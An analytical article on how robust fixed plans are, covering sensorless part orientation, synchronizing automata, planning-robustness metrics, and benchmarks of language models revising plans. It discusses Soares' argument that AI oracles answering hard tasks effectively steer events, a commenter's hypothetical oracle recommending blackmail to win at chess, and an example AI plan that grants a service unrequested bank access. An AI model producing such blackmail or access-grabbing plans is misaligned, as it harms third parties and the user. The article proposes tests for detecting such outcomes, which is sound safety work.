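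A plan can also avoid whatever varies. If the trains are unreliable but the footpath is reliable, directions for walking don't need to mention trains. Or a plan can leave a margin for disturbances. The old invitation card that recommended the first train of the day was robust because it left so much time, and a slow driver can survive a bump that would throw a faster car off the road.

Both methods have a drawback, and the planner must decide how much of it to accept without knowing what will happen. The guest gives up half an hour every evening, even when nothing goes wrong. The host also has to know how long delays can be. If they can last two hours, setting out at 6:00 works only half the time, and the directions don't help on the other evenings. An adaptive plan that lets the guest switch to a coach might need less spare time, because she would use the coach only when she needed it.

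### Orienting parts without sensors

A fixed plan can do better still if the surroundings bring different starting points to the same end point. Suppose a robot somewhere in an empty square room has to reach the north-west corner. It can drive north for long enough to reach the north wall from anywhere in the room, then drive west for just as long. It ends up in the corner without finding out where it started. *Orienting Polygonal Parts without Sensors* (Goldberg, 1993) gives this example and applies the same idea to a practical problem in factories.

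Machines that make small parts often deliver them lying at any angle, and the next machine needs them all lying the same way. A robot could photograph each part and turn it, but cameras cost money and make errors. In *An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation*, Erdmann and Mason (1988) dropped parts into a tray and tilted it. A part slides into a wall, along it or into a corner, and some tilts reduce the number of ways it can be lying. For some parts, a series of tilts leaves only one possibility. They wrote a program that finds such a series, ran the results on a tray attached to an industrial robot, and reported that "sometimes the programs work". They described these plans as using "mechanical decisions in place of environmental inquiries". The plan has no instruction such as "if the part lies lengthwise, tilt left", but parts that lie differently move differently under the same tilt.

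Goldberg used a gripper with two parallel jaws that close on a part, turn it until it lies flat against them, and open again. One of his examples is a rectangle one and a half times as long as it is wide, which may start at any angle. Two squeezes are enough:

1. The jaws close. The rectangle turns until either its long sides or its short sides lie flat against them, depending on how it lay before. An unlimited number of possible angles has become two.
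2. The jaws open, and the gripper turns by 45 degrees. In both cases, the long sides are now 45 degrees away from lying flat against the jaws.
3. The jaws close again. A rectangle of this shape turns onto its long sides whenever they are less than about 56 degrees from flat, so it does so in both cases. One case needs a clockwise turn and the other an anticlockwise turn, and both end at the same angle.

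The 45 degrees are 11 below the limit of 56, so besides merging different starting orientations, the plan still works if something knocks the part up to 11 degrees out of line between the squeezes. However, the plan can leave the part in either of two orientations 180 degrees apart, which matters for most shapes but not for a rectangle. Goldberg dealt with this by having one jaw touch the part first and push it before the other closes.

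His planning program works backwards. It finds the widest range of angles that one squeeze reduces to a single result, which for the rectangle is 113 degrees. It then looks for a wider range that one squeeze narrows enough to fit inside the first, and repeats this until no wider range is possible. For the rectangle, the next range covers 180 degrees, and the remaining angles are equivalent to these by symmetry.

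Goldberg proved that such a plan exists for every flat part with a polygonal outline, even one with hollows, because the jaws never touch them. In the main step of the proof, the jaws squeeze a part that could lie at any angle within a range of some width. Averaged over all positions of the range, its width is the same after the squeeze as before. So either the squeeze narrows the range at some position, and the program can go on to a wider range, or the squeeze never changes the range's width. The second case arises only when turning the part by that width makes no difference to how the jaws turn it, and then the program has finished.

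The proof assumes that there is no friction between the part and the jaws and that both jaws touch the part at once. In laboratory trials at two universities, the versions with a push worked as predicted almost every time, but occasionally a part failed to settle against the jaw. Goldberg suspected that the push was too short or that he had misjudged the part's centre of mass. The plan can cope with any starting angle, but his proof doesn't cover these two disturbances, so they can still make the plan fail.

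### What the merging costs

Araújo, Cameron and Steinberg (2015), in *Between primitive and 2-transitive*, describe a pocket calculator that has an On button but no Off button. To switch it off, you hold Shift and press On, but Shift has no effect if the calculator is already off. You can still be sure of switching it off without seeing the screen if you first press On, which leaves it on whatever its state was, and then press Shift and On together. If the calculator had only one button, which toggled it between on and off, no blind sequence would work, because the two possible starting states would always lead to different final states.

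They also describe a square part with a tab on one side, which moves along a conveyor belt. One device turns it by 90 degrees, and another does so only if the tab points up. This has the same structure as the four-state machine, and the shortest sequence that always leaves the tab on the same side has nine steps. For a similar machine with *n* states, the shortest blind sequence has (n − 1)² steps. *List of Results on the Černý Conjecture and Reset Thresholds for Synchronizing Automata* (2025) credits the proof to Jan Černý, who also conjectured that no machine with *n* states needs more, if any blind sequence works on it. With 100 states, that is 9,801 steps, while an executor who could see the state would need at most 99.

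Machines like Černý's need unusually long sequences. Araújo and colleagues cite proofs that a large machine with randomly chosen rules very probably has a blind sequence that works, usually with not many more steps than the machine has states. These proofs may not apply to systems whose rules were designed, such as a railway timetable, and a planner must still know the rules to find the sequence.

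*Sensorless Pose Determination using Randomized Action Sequences* describes simulations and robot experiments in which a long enough series of random actions brought an object to a known position, at least under some circumstances. If 200 random tilts work as well as a carefully planned series of 200, the planned series deserves no extra credit, however robust it is. A planner who needs only five tilts deserves credit for choosing them, because five random ones would probably fail.

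### Plans that set something else going

Suppose the host's letter reads only, "At half past six, ring the taxi firm on the square and give them this address." This is a fixed plan, because neither step depends on anything the guest observes. Yet it can still work if a road is closed, an underpass is flooded or the car won't start, even if the host thought of none of these problems. The driver turns round, the navigation software finds another route, or the firm sends a second car.

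Soares argued that plans for hard tasks have to use something of this kind. He made the argument in a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a post by the LessWrong writer Raemon about the dialogue between Ngo and Yudkowsky. Soares asks readers to imagine a planner who tries to write down in advance everything a person doing biological experiments should do. The planner must name the next experiment for each possible result, then another for each result of that one, and so on. Even with only two possible results per experiment, a series of 30 has about a billion possible courses, and the experimenter will follow only one of them.

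The many branches would also be hard to write, because the right response to a surprising result is often to rethink the subject. To write that response in advance, the planner would have to work out new theories for results that will never occur. It is much easier to write "do some science and digest the actual results" and leave the rest to whoever carries out the plan. Soares writes, "Reasoners are a way of compressing plans". A reasoner can respond to a great many possible observations but has to work through only the ones that occur.

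He concluded that if people ask an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions, for a plan to do something very hard, one of four things will happen. The oracle will find no plan, run out of memory and time, produce a plan that includes running a reasoner while events unfold, or ask people to keep sending it observations and return one action at a time, each hard to understand on its own. In the first two cases the oracle is useless. In the third, people need to make sure that the reasoner in the plan has acceptable aims. In the fourth, they need to make sure that the oracle itself does, and calling it an oracle is falsely reassuring because it is steering events as they happen.

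Another commenter gave an example of the fourth outcome. An oracle that had to beat a chess grandmaster might say to open with the queen's pawn, look at the board and ask for another plan, instead of listing a reply to every possible move. The commenter also imagined an oracle that chose plans only by their chance of success. It might tell the player to ask the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid, where he had an affair, so that the grandmaster would fear exposure and try to lose. Hardly any surprise on the board could then prevent the player's win, because the grandmaster would adjust his own moves to allow it.

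Soares's argument is persuasive about long research projects, but it overlooks the cases between its two extremes. A torpedo that steers by its error is one such case, because a single simple rule handles currents, bent fins and swerves. The number of contingencies therefore matters less than how many different responses they require and whether a simple rule can produce those responses. Soares allowed that a cure for cancer might need only an enormous amount of fast trial and error. He doubted that this would be enough for what he and Yudkowsky call a pivotal act, one large enough to change humanity's prospects of surviving advanced AI, and said he knew of no such act that a plan could achieve without one of his four outcomes.

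### A book for beating Magnus Carlsen

Soares had said that even chess is too complicated for a plan that gives all the moves at the start. Several commenters disagreed about the milder question of whether a superintelligent author could write a book of ordinary length that would let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, at least once.

One proposal was to look for forcing lines, sequences in which the opponent has only one sensible reply at each turn. The book would then need to cover only a few branches. Top players sometimes play a chess program's first choice ten times in a row, even in games that nobody selected for predictability. If the book covered more than half of what Carlsen was likely to do, and every line in it won, the beginner would be the favourite.

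A sceptic tried to estimate the chances. He or she generously assumed that the beginner could memorise 1,000 moves, ten to a page in a book of 100 pages, and that Carlsen would play normally and resign when he was losing. Small uncertainties still add up. If each reply in a line of 40 moves is 98 per cent certain, the whole line has a probability of 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 per cent. Real openings are far less certain. The sceptic followed one through a database of games, with the beginner playing white, and noted how often black gave the expected reply:

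| Move | Share of games with the expected reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 72% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 4 | 100% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 6 | 85% |

The first two figures come from Carlsen's own games and the others from everyone's. Multiplied together, they give a 20 per cent chance that the game would still be in the book after six moves, in a position that perhaps slightly favours *black*. A typical game lasts about 30 moves. If the later replies were no easier to predict, the line would last that long about once in 2,800 games. Those replies might be easier to predict, since a player in trouble has fewer good moves, but the book's moves would also have to turn an even position into a won one. The person who had suggested forcing lines accepted that they wouldn't work.

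A fixed plan that is robust to random disturbances may not be very robust against someone who has read it. If Carlsen suspected that his opponent had prepared, he could deliberately choose a reply that he plays in 1 per cent of his games and leave his opponent's book on the first move. Bad weather doesn't change in response to the guest's directions.

Another suggestion was that the author could predict Carlsen's moves, in which case half a page would be enough. The sceptic replied that Carlsen's moves depend on his mood and on the games he has played since the author finished the book. A fixed plan needs no robustness if the planner has perfect foresight, because nothing departs from what the planner expected.

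The book could also teach. Chess players already use ideas such as pressure and centralisation to judge positions without calculating every move. A perfect book might introduce a hundred better ideas, memorable enough that a beginner could see at once what was wrong with a strong player's move. The sceptic thought readers would still need practice, since advice about when to capture doesn't help someone who doesn't notice that a capture is possible. But after others cited research on "machine teaching", in which carefully chosen examples greatly speed up learning, the sceptic agreed that better teaching material might have a large effect. This seems to be the stronger case for the book, though nobody tested it. It would succeed by making the reader better at adapting, so it wouldn't show that a fixed list of moves can win.

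Soares then agreed that chess plans might be compressible without a full reasoner, that compression in general comes in degrees, and that his comment had oversimplified this. He had mainly wanted to show that "but my AI only generates plans" doesn't settle whether the AI is safe. People still need to know how the plan became short enough to write down, what kind of thinking it sets in motion, and why that thinking should lead to good results. He still hadn't found a pivotal act that would need only shallow reactions to events, but he encouraged others to look for one.

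### Can a plan do without the delegate?

The post under discussion claims that most plans likely to cure cancer involve building or becoming something that pursues goals. One commenter wanted to limit this claim to simple plans, because for every plan to build a powerful reasoner and give it the problem, there should be another plan to do directly what that reasoner would have done. The direct plan delegates nothing, but it may be vastly longer. On this view, the hard problems may be precisely those for which the direct plan is much longer than the delegating one. A reply pointed out that a limited list of plans might not include the direct one, because it would be too long. With an unlimited list, "most plans" has no meaning without a weight for each plan, and any workable weighting will favour short ones.

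The equivalence holds only if the longer plan is allowed to adapt. A taxi driver takes the bridge on some evenings and the tunnel on others, depending on which is open. Directions with a branch for each case could match everything the driver does, but a fixed list of turns could match only one of the routes. In Touchette and Lloyd's terms, the driver's choice carries information about the roads, and a fixed list can't carry any, however long it is. Somebody also has to write the longer plan. If this means working out what the driver would do on every possible evening, the planner does the delegate's work in advance, along with a great deal of work for situations that never arise.

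### Where the adjustment happens

When the guest sets out at 6:00, the host has already adjusted the plan to allow for delays. With the rectangle, the adjustment happens in the gripper, where the same squeeze turns one part clockwise and another anticlockwise. Goldberg found an order of squeezes that makes use of this. The taxi driver adjusts during the journey, and the letter only sets the driver going.

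These plans fail for different reasons. The early start fails when a delay is longer than the host imagined. The squeezes fail when the physics differs from what Goldberg assumed, for instance when a part sticks to a jaw. The taxi fails when the firm is closed, or when the driver has a reason to go somewhere else. But the driver can deal with problems that neither host nor guest would have thought of, which the other two plans would survive only by luck.

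Whether something counts as a process that brings different starting points to the same result or as a delegate that adapts depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the system. If one looks only at the letter and the guest's arrival, the taxi firm works like the walls of the square room, because many different evenings lead to the same result.

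## How has the robustness of plans been tested so far?

Automated planning is a branch of AI that builds programs to find sequences of actions. Researchers in the field measure how well a plan holds up because, when events depart from it, repairing or replacing it can take a lot of computing and interrupt work already under way. They usually run a finished plan in simulation under many altered conditions and count how often it still reaches its goal.

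Percassi, Castellanos-Paez and colleagues (2025) turned this into a general method in *An Approach to Quantify Plans Robustness in Real-world Applications*. They sort a plan's possible starting conditions into three regions. In the *validity region*, the executor can carry out every step and reaches the goal. In the *executability region*, the executor can carry out every step but misses the goal. In the *failure region*, the executor can't carry out some step. If the guest with the fixed directions makes every connection but gets to the table at 8:20, her evening belongs to the executability region. If someone cancels the 6:15 train, it belongs to the failure region.

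The method is meant for plans with an empty failure region, which are called *execution-invariant*. The fixed plans for the four-state machine are execution-invariant because the executor can press either button in any state. With this restriction, one can always ask how far from the goal a plan ended up, but the method leaves out a very common way for plans to fail, in which a step becomes impossible to carry out.

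Robustness is then the probability that the plan succeeds, as in the dinner example. The disturbance set may come from historical records or from a model of the uncertainty. It covers only the starting conditions, but Percassi and colleagues include physical constants such as air resistance among these, so they can vary them too.

Nobody can try every start, so they estimate the probability from a sample. Before any trials, they treat every robustness *r* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the plan succeeds in *S* trials out of *N*, the plausibility of each value becomes proportional to

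r^S × (1 − r)^(N − S),

which statisticians call a Beta distribution. Cutting 2.5 per cent off each end leaves an interval that contains the true robustness with 95 per cent probability. (If the plan always succeeds or always fails, the whole 5 per cent comes off one end.) With 45 successes in 90 trials, the interval runs from about 40 to 60 per cent. With 500 in 1,000, it runs from 47 to 53. The interval allows for a small sample, but not for a distribution that misrepresents the real world.

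### A car that has to stop in the right place

Their worked example is a car on a straight road. It starts from rest and must come to a near standstill between positions 99 and 101. A plan is a list of times at which to raise or lower the acceleration. The slow plan takes 25 units of time, and the fast one takes 17 and changes the acceleration more often. Both work if the planner has correctly estimated two constants, the strength of each change in acceleration and the amount of drag. Percassi and colleagues let both estimates be wrong by up to a certain percentage, ran 1,000 trials for each case and obtained these intervals:

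| Largest error in the estimates | Slow plan | Fast plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.54 to 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.18 to 0.22 | 0.09 to 0.12 |
| 10% | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.04 to 0.07 |

They attribute the slow plan's advantage to its lower speed. Drag begins only above a certain speed, and the slow plan mostly keeps the car below it, so a wrong estimate of drag hardly matters.

The same fact explains the steep fall down the column. Without drag, the distance the car covers is proportional to its acceleration. If the plan would stop the car at exactly 100 under the expected conditions, an error of up to 1 per cent in the acceleration makes it stop between 99 and 101, which is the range that counts as success. An error of up to 5 per cent spreads the stopping points from 95 to 105, and only a fifth of that range counts as success. With an error of up to 10 per cent, only a tenth of the range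 does. The slow plan's robustness therefore ranges from almost perfect to rather poor, depending on how accurately someone has measured the car.

The fast plan spends time above the threshold, so an error in either estimate moves its stopping point. Its scores also fall to roughly a fifth and then a tenth of their first value. If the plan worked only when both estimates were nearly right, its scores would fall to about a twenty-fifth and then a hundredth. Some combinations of errors evidently cancel out, as we would expect if stronger acceleration can make up for higher drag.

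### Allowing for near misses

Stopping at 101.5 instead of 101 may not matter, so Percassi and colleagues define a second score, *B-robustness*, which counts a run as a success if it ends within a distance *B* of the goal. The tester chooses how to measure distance, as long as it is zero when the goal is met and positive otherwise. They also search for the smallest *B* that gives a required robustness by repeatedly testing the midpoint of a range of tolerances and keeping the upper or lower half depending on the result.

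For the slow plan with errors of up to 5 per cent, reaching a robustness of 90 per cent requires accepting stops between 95.5 and 104.5, so the smallest tolerance is 3.5. Someone who has to park the car may find this tolerance more useful than a robustness of 20 per cent, which doesn't distinguish a plan that just misses from one that misses badly.

They tried the method on traffic lights along a main road corridor in Yorkshire, England. The goal was for enough vehicles to pass along each stretch of the corridor without too many leaving it at the far end, where they would congest the next area. They derived 90 instances from sensor records for 8:00 a.m. on weekdays in January and February 2022. The instances differed in how many vehicles were on each road and what share of them turned off at each junction. The researchers then took plans that a planning program had produced for ten of the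 days and ran each plan on all 90 instances.

Robustness varied considerably from one day's plan to another, but much less between the two rules of thumb used to guide the program's search. Most plans needed a tolerance of about 5 per cent for the observed share of successes to reach 90 per cent, but about 20 per cent for the more cautious lower end of the interval to reach it. Much of that gap probably comes from the small sample. With 90 trials, the observed share reaches 90 per cent at 81 successes, while the lower end of the interval reaches it only at 87.

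The second trial used a simulated two-armed robot that bends a jointed object with five links into a required shape. Ten angles describe the object's pose. Percassi and colleagues produced 1,000 starting poses by adding a random error, typically about 15 degrees, to each angle of one pose, and they tested ten plans on them. They acknowledge that these errors don't represent any real system. The cautious and observed figures differed little this time, as one would expect with 1,000 trials. The plotted scores go no higher than about 0.3, so even the best plan failed from most of the poses. Percassi and colleagues describe the plans as generally robust, which overstates the result unless a wide tolerance is acceptable.

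### Other things that can go wrong

In *Exploration of the Robustness of Plans* (2006), Fox, Howey and Long had tested existing plans against a different kind of disturbance, uncertainty in the timing of actions, as when a guest carries out each instruction a few minutes early or late. The car plans might do badly on such a test because Percassi and colleagues assume that the driver makes every change at exactly the planned moment. A driver who brakes late can overshoot even if the planner has measured the car perfectly.

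*Robustness in Probabilistic Temporal Planning* (Brooks, Reed and colleagues, 2015) assigned probabilities to how long each action would take and defined robustness as the likelihood that the whole schedule succeeds. Earlier measures of a schedule's flexibility did not account for what people know about likely delays, so a schedule with plenty of slack in the wrong places could look flexible and still fail most of the time.

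The planner may also be unsure what an action does or requires. The host might not know, for example, whether the bus takes cash. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (2011) measures a plan's robustness with a weighted count of the ways to fill in the missing facts that would let the plan work. It also looks at how to find a plan with a required level of robustness, and notes that this often takes extra or more expensive actions.

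*Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026) tests a planned rover route that takes 20.15 hours, against a limit of 24. Of 200 simulated runs of that one plan, 199 (99.5 per cent) finished in time. The Beta formula gives a range of about 97 to 99.9 per cent for the true rate. The spare 3.85 hours let the rover absorb delays before anything has to change.

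### Surviving the worst case

All these tests give each disturbance a weight, but *On Verifying and Generating Robust Plans for Planning Tasks with Exogenous Events* (Chrpa and Karpas, 2024) uses no weights. It lists the outside events that could happen, and calls a fixed plan robust only if it succeeds under every possible sequence of them, however unlikely, whether they occur before, between or after its steps.

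In one example, a robot submarine has to travel along a row of four squares to collect a sample from the last one. A ship may move into the third square at any time, and the submarine can't enter an occupied square. A ship that moves onto the submarine destroys it. The plan "move, move, move, collect" is therefore not robust. It would be robust if the submarine could dive under the ship.

To verify a plan, one lists every situation that outside events could produce from the start and checks that the first step is possible in all of them. One then applies that step to each situation, adds any situations that further events could produce, and repeats the process for the next step. After the last step, the goal must hold in every resulting situation.

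Chrpa and Karpas found two ways to test a plan's robustness without listing all the situations that could arise. The first uses an ordinary planning program to search for a sequence of events that would make the plan fail. The plan is robust if no such sequence exists. Otherwise, the program's output shows how the plan can fail. In general, this search is as hard as planning itself. The second method is quicker. It tracks every value that each fact about the world might have taken, and rejects the plan if a step relies on a fact that might have changed. It never accepts a plan that isn't robust, but it may reject a robust one because it overestimates what can happen. For example, it may treat a ship as able to reach a distant square when the ship has fuel for only two moves.

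They built six tasks in each of three simulated worlds and made sure that every task had at least one robust plan. A standard planning program then produced a plan for each task while ignoring outside events altogether. Eight of the 18 plans passed:

| World | Plans that passed |
|---|---|
| Submarines that stay on the surface | 5 of 6 |
| A submarine that can dive | 1 of 6 |
| Robots that carry fragile items | 2 of 6 |

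In the third world, a fragile item may crack if a robot carries something else in its other hand, but the program usually filled both hands because this saved trips. Both checking methods gave the same result on all 18 plans, in under 0.3 seconds each.

When Chrpa and Karpas searched for robust plans directly, they found one for every task. The robust plan was only two to four steps longer than the original in tasks where the original had failed. The search could be slow, though, and the longest took more than 14 minutes.

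In a related paper, *On Verifying Linear Execution Strategies in Planning Against Nature* (2024), the same two researchers, Chrpa and Karpas, allow each step to wait for a stated condition. The submarine could then be told to enter the third square once that square is clear of ships. The order of the steps is still fixed in advance, but their timing depends on what the executor observes, so this is a simple kind of adaptive plan.

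### Average or worst case?

A plan that passes the worst-case test has a robustness of 100 per cent for the listed events, whatever their weights. But no number of successful random trials can prove that a plan would pass the worst-case test. After 1,000 successes in 1,000 random runs, the lower end of the interval from Percassi and colleagues is 99.7 per cent, so the plan could still fail once in every few hundred attempts.

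The worst-case verdict is also crude because it doesn't distinguish a plan that fails once in a million runs from one that always fails. Hardly any directions to the dinner would pass, since some combination of mishaps can stop almost anyone from arriving by eight. A host choosing between a plan that works on 60 evenings in a hundred and one that works on 95 needs to compare their average success rates.

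The worst case is the more suitable test when a single failure is unacceptable, or when nobody can say how likely the events are. It is also the right test against an opponent who can choose the disturbance, as Carlsen can against a prepared beginner. Both tests cover only the events that somebody has listed. The submarine's robust plan, for example, protects it from the ships in the model but could still fail if it met a fishing net, which the model leaves out.

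### Language models that revise a trip

The plans in these studies come from programs that search a formal model of the world. Language models can write plans for almost anything in ordinary words, which makes their plans harder to test. Much of the research so far concerns travel.

Geng and Chang (2025), in *REALM-Bench*, set out eleven planning problems, several of which include disruptions. In one, a family has to coordinate airport trips and cooking so that everyone can have Thanksgiving dinner together at six. The father's flight should land at 1 pm, but at 10 am he learns that it will land at 4 pm. According to Geng and Chang, the language-model systems of the time did not change the plan until 1 pm, three hours after the news. Their worked example gives performance figures for a ride-sharing task with no disruption, where GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 both met all the deadlines but used routes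 totalling 123 km when 87 km would have been enough.

There are more figures in Karmakar, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *TripTide*. They gave three language models 1,000 travel plans, each with a disruption such as a cancelled flight or an overbooked hotel, and asked for a revised itinerary. The strictest score is the share of revised plans that satisfy both the traveller's stated requirements and a set of common-sense rules:

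| Model | 3-day trips | 5-day trips | 7-day trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29% | 42% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 29% | 16% |
| Phi-4-mini | 18% | 6% | 3% |

Another measure was how often a model responded to the disruption with a meaningful change. On seven-day trips, Phi-4-mini scored 100 per cent on this and 3 per cent on the strict measure. Its plans changed, as James's test requires, but rarely still reached the goal.

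Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Flash on 500 itineraries in which one flight, hotel or attraction had become unavailable. A valid repair existed in 375 cases, and in the other 125 the right answer was that the trip was no longer possible. All three are older models, and two of them are small.

In one setup, the language model only extracted the traveller's requirements, and a conventional solver then built a new itinerary. This gave the right outcome in 97 per cent of cases with Gemini, 91 with Qwen and 85 with DeepSeek. In another, the model edited the existing itinerary itself and was right in 88 per cent of cases with Gemini, 67 with Qwen and 89 with DeepSeek. A repair program that used no language model was right in 97 per cent of cases. It changed only one item per successful repair, while the solver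 changed between six and seven and kept about two-thirds of the original bookings.

Both studies measure whether a planner, once told of a change, can write another plan. Neither includes a traveller who keeps to the old one. Yuan and colleagues would have had little reason to include one, because every disruption in their study removes something the itinerary relies on, so the old plan would always fail. As with the mouse and the moved cheese, the results are evidence about the planner, but not about how well the first itinerary would work for a traveller who can't consult the planner again.

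### Following the plan or revising it

Robot experiments come closer to the comparison one would want, in which the planner, task and disturbances stay the same and the robot either follows its plan or revises it on the way. In *ActOR*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-6.1 Sol to plan for a humanoid robot that tidies an operating room after surgery. In simulation, the robot had to fetch an object, move two objects, or find and throw away used supplies. In one version, the model received a report after each failure and could try again or change the plan, while in the other, the attempt ended at the first failure the robot reported.

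| Disturbance | No revision | Revision allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 28 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Robot stops 1 to 2 metres from the target | 2 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Someone moves the object at least half a metre | 3 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| First grasp is 5 to 8 cm off | 0 of 18 | 5 of 18 |
| All added disturbances | 5 of 60 | 31 of 60 |

Revision raised the success rate by 43 percentage points when the researchers added disturbances, and by 37 when they didn't. Even the runs without added disturbances had many disturbances, because walking and grasping often go wrong on their own.

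Zhang and colleagues point out that the version without revision also can't repeat a failed step, so the gap reflects both retrying and replanning. This matters for judging written plans because an adaptive plan could easily include an instruction such as "if the grasp fails, try again", which the executor could follow without a language model. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap a few such instructions would have closed.

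*AEROS* (2026) reports a simpler case, in which a robot's attempt to align a part failed 30 per cent of the time. The robot succeeded in 70 of 100 trials when it followed its original plan to the end, and in all 100 when the planner reconsidered the plan after every step. The 70 per cent success rate is what one would expect if the unrevised plan succeeded exactly when the alignment did. If the alignment had failed only 10 per cent of the time, the same plan would presumably have succeeded in about 90 trials.

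The contrast is starkest in *VLCP* (2026), where a model writes a control program for a robot arm. The arm completed 35 per cent of its tasks when the model could rewrite the program at short intervals, and almost none when the model had to write the whole program before the arm moved. A program written in advance isn't necessarily a fixed plan, because it can contain instructions to look and respond, but any such instructions in these programs weren't enough for the arm to succeed at more than a few tasks.

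However, revising a plan doesn't always help. *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (2025) tested GPT-4.1-mini on a block-handling task, without revision and with five ways of revising. The model reached the goal in 62 per cent of runs without revision, and in 58 to 88 per cent with it, depending on the method. In the method that scored 58 per cent, the model did not build on its previous plan when it made a new one. Revising this way did little good, though the difference from 62 per cent is too small to prove that it did harm.

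Whether a new plan helps also depends on whether the planner can represent what went wrong. *REAP* (2026) studies a planner that isn't a language model and divides a table into a grid of cells. When the robot misread which cells were occupied, or when a grasp failed, one new plan rescued at least 85 per cent of the runs that needed one. It rescued only 7 to 19 per cent when objects came to rest 5 or 10 millimetres from the centre of their cells. The grid can't record such a small shift, so the new plan tended to fail in the same way as the old one.

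Sometimes the choice of planner makes no difference. *Alpha* (2026) compared a language model with a hand-written script in undisturbed runs and under a range of physical faults. Each succeeded in the same 33 of 60 runs. The paper presents this as evidence that the language model reasons no worse than the script under physical disturbance, but it is at least as good evidence that the arm and its basic skills decided the outcome. Compared with the script, the language model's plans added nothing in these runs. The two differed only in 15 further runs, in which the experimenters corrupted the planner's output. The script succeeded in all of them and the language model in none.

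Newer models are better at repairing plans than at writing them from scratch. *TREK* (2026), the collection of travel tasks from which Yuan and colleagues drew their cases, reports that GPT-5.6 produced an itinerary that met every requirement in 46 per cent of 533 solvable tasks, compared with 7 per cent for the median model. A traveller could physically have carried out 86 per cent of GPT-5.6's itineraries, but only about half met all of the traveller's stated and implied requests. Many of these plans would therefore miss their target even without a disturbance.

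### Success at a goal that the tester chose

Each of these tests measured the rate of success at a goal stated beforehand, not how much the plan contributed to that success. In the test with submarines on the surface, five of the six plans withstood anything the ships could do, although the program that wrote them had ignored the ships. Chrpa and Karpas had placed the ships' routes in the middle of the grid with one submarine on either side, and the shortest plans mostly kept each submarine on its own side, so their robustness came mostly from the layout.

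A baseline would help separate the two, but few of the studies have one. Percassi and colleagues, for example, don't report how often the Yorkshire corridor's usual signal settings would have met the goal.

The score also depends on what the tester includes in the goal. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 language models write and revise itineraries timed to the minute, and used a simulated traveller to judge the experience. The models tended to produce exhausting trips that a test of feasibility alone would have passed. In *TripTide*, a language model acting as judge preferred the revised three-day trips, while the automatic checks favoured the five-day ones.

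A plan may be robust in producing outcomes that nobody thought to measure. Suppose one of the Yorkshire signal plans keeps traffic moving along the corridor nearly every morning by holding cars back in the side streets. It would produce queues in those streets just as reliably, but a tester who counted only the vehicles on the corridor would miss them. Looking for such outcomes is harder than checking a stated goal, because the tester has to decide what to measure without knowing what the plan is for.

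## How could a plan from an AI system be tested before anyone carries it out?

Planning researchers usually test plans against a goal that somebody has stated, in a world simple enough to simulate. Someone who gets a plan from an AI system is in a harder position. She wants to know whether the plan will work, but also whether it will reliably bring about anything she didn't ask for, and she wants to know before she acts on it. There is no standard test for this. The following procedure is a proposal, assembled from methods that already exist for other purposes:

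1. List the outcomes to watch. Start with the target and add outcomes that nobody requested, such as a change in who controls an account.
2. Choose a disturbance set, using records where there are any. Include mistakes by the executor, and some disturbances that work directly against each outcome on the list.
3. Run the plan many times in a *simulator*, a model of the world that a computer can run, with new disturbances each time.
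4. Run the baseline under the same disturbances.
5. Look for outcomes that happen in nearly every run with the plan and much less often without it.
6. Freeze each instruction to observe, branch or delegate, so that the executor does whatever the instruction would have led to if everything had gone as expected. Run the plan again and record how much less often each outcome happens.

Percassi and colleagues did much of this for cars and traffic lights, though with one stated goal and no baseline. The freezing comes from Bostock's measure.

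### A week's flour

Suppose a baker needs 18 sacks of flour between Tuesday and Saturday and asks an AI system how to avoid running out. It gives her this plan:

- On Monday evening, count the sacks and order enough from the mill to bring the total to 20.
- Also on Monday, give an online purchasing service access to the bakery's bank account.
- If the mill's lorry hasn't come by noon on Tuesday, tell the service to buy the same amount from anyone who can deliver that day.

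The baker expects to have 8 sacks left on Monday, but in 20 per cent of weeks she has only 5. The lorry doesn't come in 10 per cent of weeks, whatever she has in stock, and the service then finds flour nine times out of ten. The plan therefore fails only when the lorry doesn't come and the service finds no flour, which happens in 1 per cent of weeks. Without the plan, she would order 12 sacks every Monday without counting, and phone round herself if the lorry didn't come, which works half the time.

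| | Flour lasts all week | Service can still use the account on Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Plan as written | 99% | 100% |
| Count frozen | 79.2% | 100% |
| Call to the service frozen | 90% | 100% |
| Both frozen | 72% | 100% |
| Baker without the plan | 76% | 0% |

With the count frozen, the baker orders 12 sacks however many are in the storeroom, and runs out in weeks that start with 5. If the tester deleted the instruction instead, the baker would order nothing and always run out. Deleting an instruction tests the whole step, so the tester has to freeze it to see how much depends on checking first. With both responses frozen, the plan does slightly worse than the baker would on her own.

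The right-hand column is for the service's access, which the baker never asked for. The plan's margin over the baseline is 100 percentage points for the access, compared with 23 for the flour. But none of the disturbances so far acts against the access, so the margin doesn't show whether anything in the plan maintains it. To find out, the tester can add a disturbance in which the bank cancels the access on Wednesday. Under this plan, the access stays cancelled. If the plan also told the baker to check the connection every evening and restore it if necessary, the access would come back, unless that instruction were frozen. This wouldn't show that the instruction is harmful, since a shop's card reader also needs to stay connected.

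### Asking the planner again

The frozen runs show what each instruction does, but not why the planner included it. To learn more about why, the tester can change a condition, as Kenton and colleagues did with the mouse, and then ask the planner for a new plan.

Suppose the tester tells the model that the mill now guarantees delivery and asks for a new plan. If the new plan leaves out the purchasing service, the access was probably just a way to get flour. If it still connects the service to the account, there must be another reason, which may only be that similar plans in the model's training data included such a step. Language models can give different answers to the same request, so the tester should ask several times under each condition and check how much the plans vary when nothing has changed.

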